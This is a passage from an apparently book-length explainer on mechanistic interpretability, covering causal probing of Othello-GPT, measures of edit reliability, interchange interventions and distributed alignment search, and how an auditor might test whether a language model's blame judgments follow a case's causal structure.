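By 2021, researchers were using causal probing to study how language models handle grammar. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used it to test for a world model in a network they called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a grid. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour. The researchers trained a transformer on 20 million lists of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, with no information about the board or which squares were next to each other. The network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. There are four possible opening moves, and when the researchers removed every game that began with one of them from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had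 not simply memorised games.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with error rates above 20%, compared with 27% to 29% on an untrained network. Non-linear probes had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer. On the untrained network they did little better than linear ones, so the probe's extra flexibility alone couldn't explain the improvement.

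To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited the activations to change the colour that the probe decoded for one square. They repeated the edit at each layer from the middle of the network onwards, because later layers could otherwise restore the original disc. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board. This worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. That result is the strongest part of the evidence, because the training data contained no such positions.

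Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were testing for the wrong property. Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to whoever is about to move. Linear probes for these labels were up to 99.6% accurate, while guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game scored 62%. The study's untrained network is a weaker comparison, since it scored at most 37%, and always answering "empty" would score about 53%. An auditor could make the same mistake with the factory by probing for whether Janet oiled the machine, when the network might instead represent whether the person responsible did.

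With the right labels, simply adding a direction to the activations worked as well as gradient descent. In the table, an error is a move that is illegal on the edited board but among the network's top predictions, or legal on that board but missing from them.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, non-linear | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
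| Change a disc's colour, linear | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc, linear | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc's colour late in the game, linear | 1.99 | 0.11 |

### One board, many rules

The late-game result is puzzling because Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about halfway through a game, the network often represented the correct moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. It may have a shortcut for positions with few empty squares. Yet editing its representation of the board still changed the moves. An edit can therefore show that a representation can change the output, even when the network may normally get most of its answer another way.

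Othello-GPT also seems to use fragmented methods to work out the board and the legal moves. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, cite a neuron with a very local rule. It marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if A4 was the last move and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule ignores who owned the discs, so it can't always be right, and other parts of the network presumably have to correct it. Singh and colleagues looked for more such rules by fitting short decision trees to the neurons. At one layer, the trees explained most of the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

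They then switched off the neurons that detect one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. As a control, they did the same in positions where another pattern made that move legal. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the test positions, compared with 0.8% of the controls. The neurons evidently contribute to the moves that their rules describe, but in most cases something else kept the move's probability from falling that far. An auditor who finds that a network represents the state of a machine hasn't shown that it has one general rule for how oil works. The network could apply version (a) to one kind of machine and version (b) to another.

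The evidence from chess is less favourable to probes. Balogh and Jelasity studied 24 chess networks. For each one, they calculated how the activations would have to change to improve the predicted move, and how they would have to change to make a probe's reading of the board more accurate. The two directions were almost at right angles, as two random directions in so large a space would be. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the network's representation of the board has little causal role in predicting moves. But their probes read the last of 12 layers, and by then a network might have finished using the board. The Othello edits began halfway through the network, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

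### How good are the edits?

When an edit has no effect, either the network doesn't use the property or the edit failed. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) gives an example from a model that identifies flags. Either of two kinds of edit could change which country the model named. When the model was asked for the country's capital, one edit changed its answer from Ottawa to Canberra, but the other left it at Ottawa. A researcher who had tried only the second might have concluded that the model doesn't use the country to find the capital.

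In the factory example, a bad edit can make either version look like the other. If the network assumes version (a) but the edit leaves enough trace of K = 0 for later layers to use, the answer stays "no", as version (b) predicts. If the network assumes version (b), the edit to K might also switch J, perhaps because the two women usually acted alike in the probe's training stories. The network then represents both women as having oiled the machine, so the answer becomes "yes", as version (a) predicts.

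Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both kinds of failure. They train separate "validation" probes, which play no part in the editing, and use them to compare the activations before and after. Completeness is how fully the edit changed the target property, and selectivity is how little it changed other properties:

completeness = 1 − (distance between the new reading and the intended one)  
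selectivity = 1 − (change in the other property's reading) / (largest possible change)

For a property with two values, the distance is the difference in probability. Suppose that after the edit, the validation probe gives a 90% probability that Kate oiled the machine. The intended probability was 100%, so completeness is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Suppose also that another probe's probability that Janet did not oil it fell from 80% to 24%. That is a change of 0.56 out of a maximum possible 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.56/0.8 = 0.3.

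They combine the two in a harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.45

An ordinary average would give 0.6. The harmonic mean more heavily penalizes edits that do well on only one measure, such as making no edit, which is perfectly selective.

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. BERT had to choose the right verb in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The edit targeted whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural, and was supposed to leave the grammatical number of the nearby noun ("keys") unchanged. The table gives each method's results at the last layer, with the settings that made it most reliable.

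| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | switches, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | switches, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | switches, non-linear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | switches, non-linear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | erases, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erases, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

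No method was reliable at every layer. The non-linear methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12, while the erasing methods were nearly always worst. INLP and AlterRep use the same probes, so their results differ because INLP erases the subject's number and AlterRep switches it. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because the validation probes were never trained on activations from a sentence whose subject was neither singular nor plural.

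More reliable edits also tended to have more effect on BERT's choice of verb. With most settings of AlterRep, BERT's accuracy fell from 98.6% to almost zero, as one would expect if it was now choosing verbs to suit the edited subject. This is limited evidence, because at the last layer "the subject is plural" and "choose the plural verb" may be the same thing. An auditor who edits the last layer of a network that blames Kate might likewise change the verdict directly and learn nothing about its causes. Earlier layers are more informative, but editing them would require the non-linear methods. High selectivity is also limited evidence, since Canby and colleagues checked only one other property and a story about blame has many.

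*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, May 2026) applied the same measures to newer models. The paper's own method edits activations without a probe, moving them in whatever direction makes the desired word ("are") more likely and the original word ("is") less likely. On the same kind of sentences, its reliability with Llama 3 8B was 0.87, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep and less than 0.5 for FGSM and PGD. On one other grammatical task, it scored lower than FGSM (0.63 compared with 0.96).

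A more basic problem for an audit is that the edit directly targets the output, so the output will change whether or not the network normally uses the subject to select the verb. The method may be useful for controlling a model, but it can't show which facts the model relies on.

Larger models may be harder to edit. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) cites a comparison by Ali and colleagues (2025), who found that one common method of adding directions became less effective as models grew.

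### From variables to arrows

Suppose an auditor shows, with good edits, that a network represents whether Kate oiled the machine (K), whether the bearing overheated (H) and whether the machine broke (B), and that all three affect its verdict. The auditor still doesn't know which of these variables the network computes from which others. It might work out B from H, or it might work out H and B separately from K. To find out, the auditor has to edit one variable and probe for the others in later layers.

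| Edit | If the network uses K → H → B | If it uses H ← K → B |
|---|---|---|
| Switch K | H and B change | H and B change |
| Switch H | B changes, K does not | neither K nor B changes |
| Switch B | neither K nor H changes | neither K nor H changes |
| Switch K but hold H at its old value | B does not change | B changes |

The auditor has to check what stays the same as well as what changes. The probe for K has to read a layer after the edit, because an edit can't affect earlier layers and finding K unchanged there proves nothing. If switching H changes the reading of B at the edited layer, the directions of the probes for H and B probably overlap. If the reading changes only some layers later, the network more likely calculated B from H.

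Even a change upstream of the edit can reflect ordinary inference from effect to cause. If the edit makes the network represent the bearing as cool, the network may infer that Kate must have oiled the machine. That inference is sensible when the network learns that a bearing is cool, but not when an intervention cools it. Nothing in the edited activations marks the change as an intervention, so this result alone doesn't show that the network has an arrow from H to K.

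The Othello work contains part of such a test. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. When they subtracted this "flipped" direction for one disc, the average number of errors in the predicted moves fell from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against a board where that disc had not flipped. But they measured the effect on the predicted moves, not on the represented board, so the result doesn't establish that the information passes through that board.

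Arora, Liu and colleagues came closer in a September 2026 experiment, *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, which tested Llama 3.1 8B on puzzles about dates. For example, if a conference runs from January to March, and another period of the same length starts in May, the model has to work out that the second period ends in July. The two-month gap isn't given in the prompt, so the model has to infer it from "January" and "March".

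The researchers varied all three months. For each pair of first and second months, they averaged the activations over every possible third month, then subtracted the overall average and the separate effects of the two months. This left only the part that depended on their combination. In the middle layers, that part was organised by the gap between the two months, so January to March had a similar pattern to April to June. From layer 18, the corresponding component for all three months was organised by the answer.

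Removing the gap component at layer 15 sharply reduced accuracy and stopped the answer component from forming later. This is evidence of a causal arrow from the represented gap to the represented answer. The model also had well-organised components for the gaps between the other two pairs of months. A probe could have read these gaps too, but removing their components made little difference, so the model barely used them.

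Removing the gap shows that the answer depends on it, but not how. A more exact test would change the gap from two months to three and check that the represented answer moves from July to August. Arora and colleagues steer the gap and report that the relation a model represents for hours carries over to months. An auditor would also want to probe for January and March after the edit, because damage to either could stop the answer from forming.

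Copying activations from another prompt can transfer more information than intended. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) uses tasks such as finding a word's opposite and translating that opposite into Spanish. The researchers copied activations into this task from a prompt that asked for the German translation of a different word's opposite. If the copied activations held only the new opposite, the model should have translated it into Spanish. On average, the original answer's score fell by 0.95, but the expected Spanish word's score rose by only 0.20 and the German word's score rose by 0.24, so the activations had apparently carried some of the German answer too.

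*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies models that reason in activations instead of written words. It changes one reasoning step, reads out the answer at a later one, and graphs which steps affect which. The graph only links steps of the calculation, so an auditor would still have to find out what each step represents.

Testing which variable a network uses is sometimes enough to expose a false causal assumption. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines stories in which people put objects into boxes and take them out. Probes could detect that an object had been removed from a box by reading the model's activations at either the word for the object or the label of the box. When the researchers erased each signal separately, only erasing the one at the object's word changed the model's answers. The model therefore marked the object as removed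 in general, not from that particular box, so it would answer wrongly if another box held the same kind of object. A network that marked the factory's machine as "oiled" in the same way, without tracking which oil points had been filled, would treat every machine as version (a).

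## How can one test whether a network computes with a particular causal model?

Editing a network's representation of K can show that its answer depends on whether Kate oiled the machine, but not how the network combines that fact with what Janet did, which is where versions (a) and (b) differ. To test a whole causal model, researchers use causal abstraction. They write down a model that the network might be using, match its variables to parts of the network, and check whether intervening on a variable has the same effect in the model as intervening on the matching part has in the network.

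### Swapping activations between two stories

The matching requires an alignment map, which says which part of the network's activations stands for which variable. Suppose an auditor thinks that a network uses version (a), and that a certain group of activations at one layer stands for K. The test has five steps:

1. Run the network on a base story in which neither woman oils the machine, and ask whether the machine will keep running.
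2. Run it on a source story in which, say, only Kate oils the machine, and record the activations in the group.
3. Run the base story again, but overwrite the group with the recorded activations. This is an interchange intervention.
4. Make the same change in the causal model: take J from the base story and K from the source story, and calculate B.
5. Check whether the network's answer agrees with the causal model's.

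The auditor repeats this for many pairs of stories. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the two answers agree. The table shows the expected results for the base story in which nobody oils the machine.

| Who oils the machine in the source story | Version (a), group stands for K | Version (b), group stands for K | Version (a), group holds the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
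| Kate only | runs | breaks | runs |
| Janet only | breaks | breaks | runs |
| Both | runs | breaks | runs |

An auditor who used only source stories in which Kate oils the machine could not tell the first column of answers from the last. The story about Janet distinguishes them, because a group that represents only K should carry nothing over from it. Testing version (b) properly would also require base stories in which Janet oils the machine, because without them version (b) predicts a breakdown every time.

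In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give an example from arithmetic. To add 17 and 25, people carry a one from the units to the tens. Nothing carries in 30 + 47. If a network has a variable for the carried one, and we overwrite it during 17 + 25 with its value from 30 + 47, the network should answer 32. Because 32 is the answer to neither problem, this would be striking evidence that the network uses such a variable. They also point out that, unlike edits that add noise or set activations to a constant, this method gives the swapped part only values that the network really produces. The combination of swapped and unswapped parts may still be one that the network would not normally produce.

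Formally, let τ translate the network's states and interventions into those of the causal model. The causal model is an abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every intervention I,

τ(network's state on x after I) = causal model's state on τ(x) after τ(I)

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the causal model. Real networks rarely satisfy this definition fully, so researchers usually report the accuracy instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, describes two simpler tests. One removes a component to see whether a behaviour disappears, and the other transplants it to see whether the behaviour appears. Neither requires a hypothesis about how the component combines with others.

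### Finding a variable that no neuron holds

Early versions of the test assumed that each variable had its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network to show how this can fail. Their network computes "both inputs are true", so it can serve as a model of a factory machine that needs oil from both women, as in version (b). It has two neurons:

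h₁ = 0.94J − 0.34K  
h₂ = 0.34J + 0.94K  
output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output means the network predicts that the machine will run. The output is 0.08 if both women oil the machine, −0.52 if only Janet does, −1.20 if only Kate does and −1.80 if neither does. All four predictions are correct, because the machine runs only if both women oil it.

Copying h₁ from one story into another shows that it does not stand for J, even though J has the larger weight. In the base story, only Kate oils the machine, so h₁ = −0.34 and h₂ = 0.94. In the source story, both women do, so h₁ = 0.60. If h₁ stood for J, copying the source value into the base story would have the same effect as both women oiling the machine, and the network would predict that the machine runs. The output is instead 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network still predicts a breakdown.

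The network does keep J and K apart, but along directions that lie at an angle of 20° to its neurons. If we rotate the axes to match, we get

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = J  
y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = K

We now copy y₁ from the source story, keep y₂ from the base story and rotate back. This gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, so the output is 0.08 and the machine runs, as version (b) predicts.

Nobody knows the right angle in a real network, which may have thousands of activations at each layer, so Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many of the rotated dimensions to give each variable. A program then makes many swaps and uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation so that the network's answers after the swaps come closer to the causal model's. The network's own weights don't change. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*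 (Asiaee, 2026) reports that later work made the method practical for large language models.

### A worked result: do both pairs match?

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a puzzle about four objects. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. They trained a three-layer network until it was always right, even for objects it had never seen. They tested three hypotheses about what the network computes before it answers. All three give the correct answer on every puzzle, so the network's answers alone could not distinguish them.

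The table gives the accuracy for a network with 16 neurons in each layer, when each variable had eight dimensions. Guessing would score about 0.50.

| What the network works out first | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| What the first object is | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

After every swap at the first layer, the network behaved as if it had computed separately whether each pair matched. Without a rotation, the best score for this hypothesis was 0.73, so a search limited to groups of neurons would have missed this perfect fit. These figures are the best of three attempts and come from the same data the program used to find the rotation. However, when Sutter, Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate test data in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025),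 they found a broadly similar pattern.

Even with a perfect score, one can be wrong about what a variable represents. The eight dimensions that seemed to represent "the first pair matches" might instead have stored the two objects, with later layers comparing them. Geiger and colleagues therefore searched within those dimensions for the identity of the first object. They scored only 0.51, so the network had apparently kept only whether the pair matched.

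The same check had the opposite result for BERT, which was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, such as "a man is talking to someone in a car" from "a man is talking to someone in a taxi". One part of its ninth layer scored 1.00 as a variable for whether the first word ("taxi") implies the second ("car"). But that part could be split into a separate representation of each word with an accuracy of 0.98, so it represented the two words rather than the relation between them. An auditor who finds a part of a network that seems to represent "Kate could have prevented the breakdown" should make the same check, because that part may only represent the facts from which this conclusion follows.

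### An invented audit of a harm rating

High accuracy can also hide a failure to distinguish two hypotheses. Suppose, in an invented audit, that a network reads stories about an act and its outcome and says whether the act was harmful. The auditor has found a location whose activations affect the answer, and considers two hypotheses about what it holds:

- **Comparison:** the rating depends on whether the person would have been better off without the act.
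- **Severity:** the rating depends only on how bad the outcome was.

The auditor makes 100 swaps at this location. In 80 of them, both hypotheses predict the same answer, because most bad outcomes in the source stories would not have happened without the act. The predictions differ in the other 20, which use stories such as one where a patient dies after treatment but would have died anyway. Copying the location's contents from that story should make the answer "not harmful" if the location holds the comparison, and "harmful" if it holds the severity.

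| | Swaps | Network matches comparison | Network matches severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses predict the same answer | 80 | 78 | 78 |
| Hypotheses predict different answers | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 86 |

The comparison hypothesis has an accuracy of 0.90 and the severity hypothesis 0.86, but 78 of the comparison hypothesis's 90 matches are also predicted by the severity hypothesis. Among the cases that only one hypothesis predicts correctly, 12 fit the comparison hypothesis and 8 fit the severity hypothesis. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about half the time. An auditor who had tested only the comparison hypothesis might report that the network's harm rating rests on a counterfactual, citing the 90% accuracy.

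The comparison hypothesis did slightly better, but it doesn't fully explain the result either. When the hypotheses agreed, the network did as they predicted 97.5% of the time. If it used the comparison, we would expect about 19 or 20 matches in the 20 swaps where the hypotheses disagreed, but there were only 12. Perhaps the location mixes the two quantities, or the network uses different rules for different kinds of story, or the alignment map works badly for unusual stories.

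The auditor should therefore choose most of the swaps from cases where the hypotheses disagree. The auditor should also look at the network's ordinary answers to those stories, which are easier to collect. If the network consistently rates the treatment as harmless when the patient would have died anyway, severity alone can't explain its ratings. The auditor still needs the swaps to find out whether this location is responsible.

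### Which methods find variables best?

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods on the same problems. One half of it concerns which components of a network matter for a task. The other half concerns causal variables, and covers five kinds of task:

- working out who received something in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to"
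- adding two-digit numbers
- answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, when the prompt states the colour
- answering multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren
- naming the country, continent or language of a city

Its multiple-choice tasks distinguish between hypotheses, which the invented audit did not do. Suppose the right answer to the base question is D, the fourth option. In the source question, the options are labeled P, Q, R and S, and the right answer is Q, the second option. Copying the variable for the answer's position from the source to the base should change the network's answer from D to B, while copying the variable for the answer's letter should change it to Q.

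For each variable, the benchmark compares several ways of choosing what to swap. Distributed alignment search constructs new directions to fit the hypothesis. Another method selects a set of individual neurons. A third selects features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. As a baseline, researchers can swap the whole activation vector. The table shows percentage accuracy at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

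| Variable | Distributed alignment search | Neurons | Sparse autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer's position, colour questions | 91 | 73 | 65 | 68 |
| Answer's position, science questions | 84 | 82 | 67 | 72 |
| City's continent | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| City's country | 64 | 59 | 57 | 53 |
| Carried one in addition | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |

Distributed alignment search did best on every variable in the table. As Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, this is unsurprising, because it is the only method that uses the causal model to build its features. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons, which was more surprising because researchers had designed the features to be easier to interpret.

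Success on some variables reveals little because they are too easy. For the letter of the answer to the colour questions, swapping the whole vector scored 100% at the best layer, presumably because copying everything late in the network also copies the answer. The variable for the carried one in addition was much harder. Results for the smaller model, Gemma 2, were no better than chance, and those for Llama were only slightly encouraging. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have such a variable, or may represent it in a way that a rotation can't isolate. We can't determine which from the benchmark, because nobody knows the correct causal model of either network.

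More flexible maps can raise the scores. In a competition based on the benchmark, one team added non-linear steps to the search. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) that the best score for a city's country rose from 64% to 79%, and for its continent from 83% to 89%. They warn that such a map might learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the network.

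### A map that can match any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that this worry is justified in principle. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, then under certain assumptions every algorithm that solves a task is a perfect abstraction of every network that solves it. Accuracy would then be 100% regardless of how the network solved the task.

Take a network that answers as in version (a), where one person's oil is enough. An absurd algorithm gives the same answers. It first works out whether the two women did the same thing (D = 1 if they did), and then predicts a breakdown if D = 1 and J = 0. Few people would expect a network to work this way. The proof nevertheless shows how to construct a map that makes the network appear to use D:

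1. There are infinitely many possible stories, but we can number them, because each is a finite string of symbols. If the network never gives two stories identical activations, the activations at any layer are enough to identify the story.
2. The map converts these activations into new coordinates, each of which identifies the whole story by itself. One real number can do this, since it can serve as a serial number. The coordinate that is supposed to stand for D therefore settles the value of D, along with everything else in the story.
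3. A swap combines the D coordinate of the source story with the other coordinates of the base story. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the map can convert it back into any unused activations we like. We can work out from the mixture what the absurd algorithm would answer, and choose activations that make the network give that answer.
4. We repeat this at each layer, with a spare coordinate to carry the information forward.

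The map in this proof is an enormous lookup table. It does the causal calculation, and the rest of the network only turns the chosen activations into an answer.

The theorem has five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Different inputs must lead to different activations at every layer. For each possible answer, every layer must have some set of activations that produces it. The network must have enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with one neuron to spare in each layer. The network must also solve the task.

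Sutter and colleagues argue that these requirements are reasonable, and prove that a newly initialised transformer almost certainly maps different inputs to different activations. But that proof ignores rounding. An activation stored in 16 bits can take at most 65,536 values, so it can't have a different value for every possible story. The theorem also requires the network to solve the task, which matters for an audit. A network that predicts that Kate's oil alone would save the machine can't match version (b) on ordinary stories, so no map can make version (b) a perfect abstraction of it. The theorem casts doubt on claims about how the network reaches its answers when several algorithms would give the same ones.

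### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, using a reversible neural network as the non-linear map. With the non-linear map, accuracy on the matching-pairs puzzle no longer dropped after the first layer. This map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

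They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the larger models they tested, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. Yet with a complex enough map, accuracy was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover the random models because they can't do the task, so this result is separate and in some ways more worrying. A powerful map, like a probe, can extract information that a random network merely preserves, and it can also learn to steer the output.

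Practical maps did have limits. For the hypothesis that a network stores the first object of the puzzle, accuracy stayed at about 50% even with a non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity, since the object's identity seemed to be present in the activations. They describe a "non-linear representation dilemma", in which a simple map may miss variables the network uses, a complex one may find variables it doesn't use, and there is no agreed way to choose between them.

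### More than one model can fit

Even with a reasonable map, a successful test may not single out one causal model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Maxime Méloux and colleagues, 2025), which Sutter and colleagues cite, showed that several algorithms can align with the same network and that a single algorithm can align with different parts of it.

Sometimes this is harmless. In a larger version of Geiger and colleagues' network, two hypotheses scored 0.99: that it works out whether each pair matches, and that it works out whether the first pair matches. These are compatible, since a network that checks each pair also checks the first. But the algorithm with D conflicts with ordinary version (a). Both predict that a machine nobody oiled will break, but they differ when we copy in the supposed variable from a story in which only Janet oils the machine. If the variable is K, the machine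 should still break, and if it is D, the machine should run. The two algorithms therefore can't both describe the same part of the network under the same map, though unrestricted maps allow each to have its own.

If a false assumption about oil appears to be in two places in the network, an auditor who tries to correct it in only one of them may not change the judgment.

### Restricting the map

The simplest response is to allow only rotations, as distributed alignment search originally did, so that the theorem no longer applies. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose as the model learned the task and came close to 100% only after full training. A useful test should behave this way, but linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so they too may have learned part of the task.

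Restricting the method to rotations is justified only if networks represent the relevant variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers arranged in a helix. A rotation can isolate the two dimensions that contain a circle and swap both, so these findings aren't necessarily counterexamples. However, rotations may not be able to isolate other representations.

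Rotations can also produce false positives, which Makelov, Lange and colleagues called interpretability illusions in a 2024 paper. Suppose one activation, u, is 1 if Kate oiled the machine and 0 if she didn't, but no later layer reads it. Another activation, v, affects the answer but is 0 in every ordinary story. A search might choose the direction halfway between them. If we copy the component in that direction from a story with u = 1 into one with u = 0, both u and v become 0.5. The answer may then change through v, although the network never uses u, and v plays no part in ordinary judgments. Copying both u and v in full would reveal the problem, since v would stay at 0 and the answer wouldn't change. Defenders of the method replied that some of these illusions come from the way researchers evaluate it, and depend on what counts as a cause.

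An auditor could restrict the map further by swapping only whole neurons. This would leave far fewer ways to fit a hypothesis by accident than a rotation does, because a rotation of BERT's 768 activations has 294,528 adjustable numbers. For years, the usual objection was that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts, but in October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that neurons are mostly understandable. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In November, Anthropic's "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

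These findings make maps based on neurons more plausible, at least as a first attempt. They don't show that each concept has its own neuron, because one concept may be spread over many neurons that each serve a single function. In MIB, which counts any single number in a layer's activations as a neuron, rotations still beat sets of neurons on the position of the answer, by 18 points for the colour questions but only two for the science questions.

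### New inputs and random networks

Auditors can also test whether a map generalizes. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new sentences, but accuracy was low when the test used different names from the training set. A map that depends on particular names has probably learned how to steer the network's output for those names, not where the network stores the relevant variable. For the factory, an auditor should train the map on some people, machines and accidents and test it on others, because rewording the same stories would be too easy a test.

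Another safeguard is to test the method on random networks, as researchers also do with probes. When Geiger and colleagues did this in 2023, distributed alignment search did no better than chance on small random networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was much larger than the input. They concluded that the method can't construct entirely new behaviours from random structure. Their results for large networks suggest that this depends on how much random structure there is to search.

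The random network is an imperfect control. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the smallest Pythia models scored lower after full training than they had with random weights, probably because training had made some of the information harder for the map to recover. A trained network that scores no better than a random one may therefore still use the variable.

### Combining partial models

When a hypothesis fails on some swaps, an auditor can look for a pattern in the failures. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes keeping the inputs that the network gets right, finding an alignment, and sorting the inputs into groups within which swaps have the predicted effect. The auditor then trains a classifier to predict a new input's group.

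In the invented audit, this might show that the 12 swaps that favoured the comparison hypothesis came from stories about actions, and the eight that favoured severity came from stories about omissions. The auditor could then propose a combined model where the network compares outcomes when someone acts but uses only the damage when someone fails to act. This model would be more useful than an accuracy of 0.90 because it predicts which future judgments will not depend on what would have happened anyway.

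Combining models also makes it easier to fit noise. With only 20 informative swaps and dozens of ways to divide the stories, some division will probably look good by chance. The auditor has to set the rule for choosing between the partial models in advance and test it on new stories, because otherwise they could add an exception to the rule after each failure.

### Stating what the conclusion depends on

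In 2026, two groups of researchers called for more explicit causal claims about networks. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions that would reveal it, and the set of hypotheses they can't distinguish with their evidence. In the invented audit, the quantity might be how much the harm rating changes when the auditor changes whether the person would have been better off without the act. If every bad outcome in the stories were avoidable, the auditor couldn't distinguish the comparison hypothesis from the severity hypothesis, however many swaps they made.

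Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a rule from economics, where researchers normally state the assumptions under which their data reveal a causal effect. They argue that a high interchange intervention accuracy can't replace such a statement. The accuracy shows that the swaps had the predicted effect, but the claim that the network uses the causal model requires further assumptions. Two of these are that the search found a genuine alignment rather than an artefact of the optimisation, and that the correspondence between the network and the causal model holds when we intervene.

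They examined ten papers and found none with a section devoted to these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They also report finding no such section in a larger sample of 30 papers, but that result is weak because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would seldom reveal whether the main text had one. The coders also often disagreed about whether an abstract partly disclosed its assumptions.

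Their proposal doesn't depend on those counts. They want researchers to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test or question each core assumption, and explain what would follow if it were false. An auditor of the harm rating might write that the claim assumes the representation is linear, the map does no calculation of its own, and the swaps activate no dormant pathway. Testing the map on stories with new people and injuries gives evidence about whether it has just memorised answers, and swapping the complete activations can help expose a dormant pathway. If the map fails on the new stories, the auditor can still report that changing those activations changes the rating, but not that they represent a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

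## Do language models' judgments of blame and harm follow the causal structure of a case?

A simple test of whether a language model's verdict follows the causal structure is to change how the factory's machine works and see whether the model still blames Kate as much. To interpret the result, an auditor also needs to know how much the verdict changes when an irrelevant detail changes.

### Changing one detail

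Suppose the story includes "The machine needs one can of oil a week, and each woman carries one can. It stands next to one window." If the auditor changes the first "one can" to "two cans", version (a) becomes version (b), because Kate's can would no longer be enough alone. Changing "one window" to "two windows" is a similar edit that doesn't affect the breakdown. The characters and the damage stay the same in all four combinations of these edits. If changing the number of windows shifts the verdict as much as changing the amount of oil needed, the verdict isn't following the causal structure.

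The auditor also has to say what Kate knew, because her blame depends on her beliefs under Chockler and Halpern's definition. If she had noticed Janet's lapse but didn't know how much oil the machine needed, a system that assigns her equal blame in both stories could be right.

For each story, the auditor asks for three things, each in a fresh conversation:

1. The causal graph, meaning which events directly affected which others.
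2. Whether the machine would have run if only Kate had oiled it, if only Janet had, and if both had.
3. A rating of Kate's responsibility from 0 to 10.

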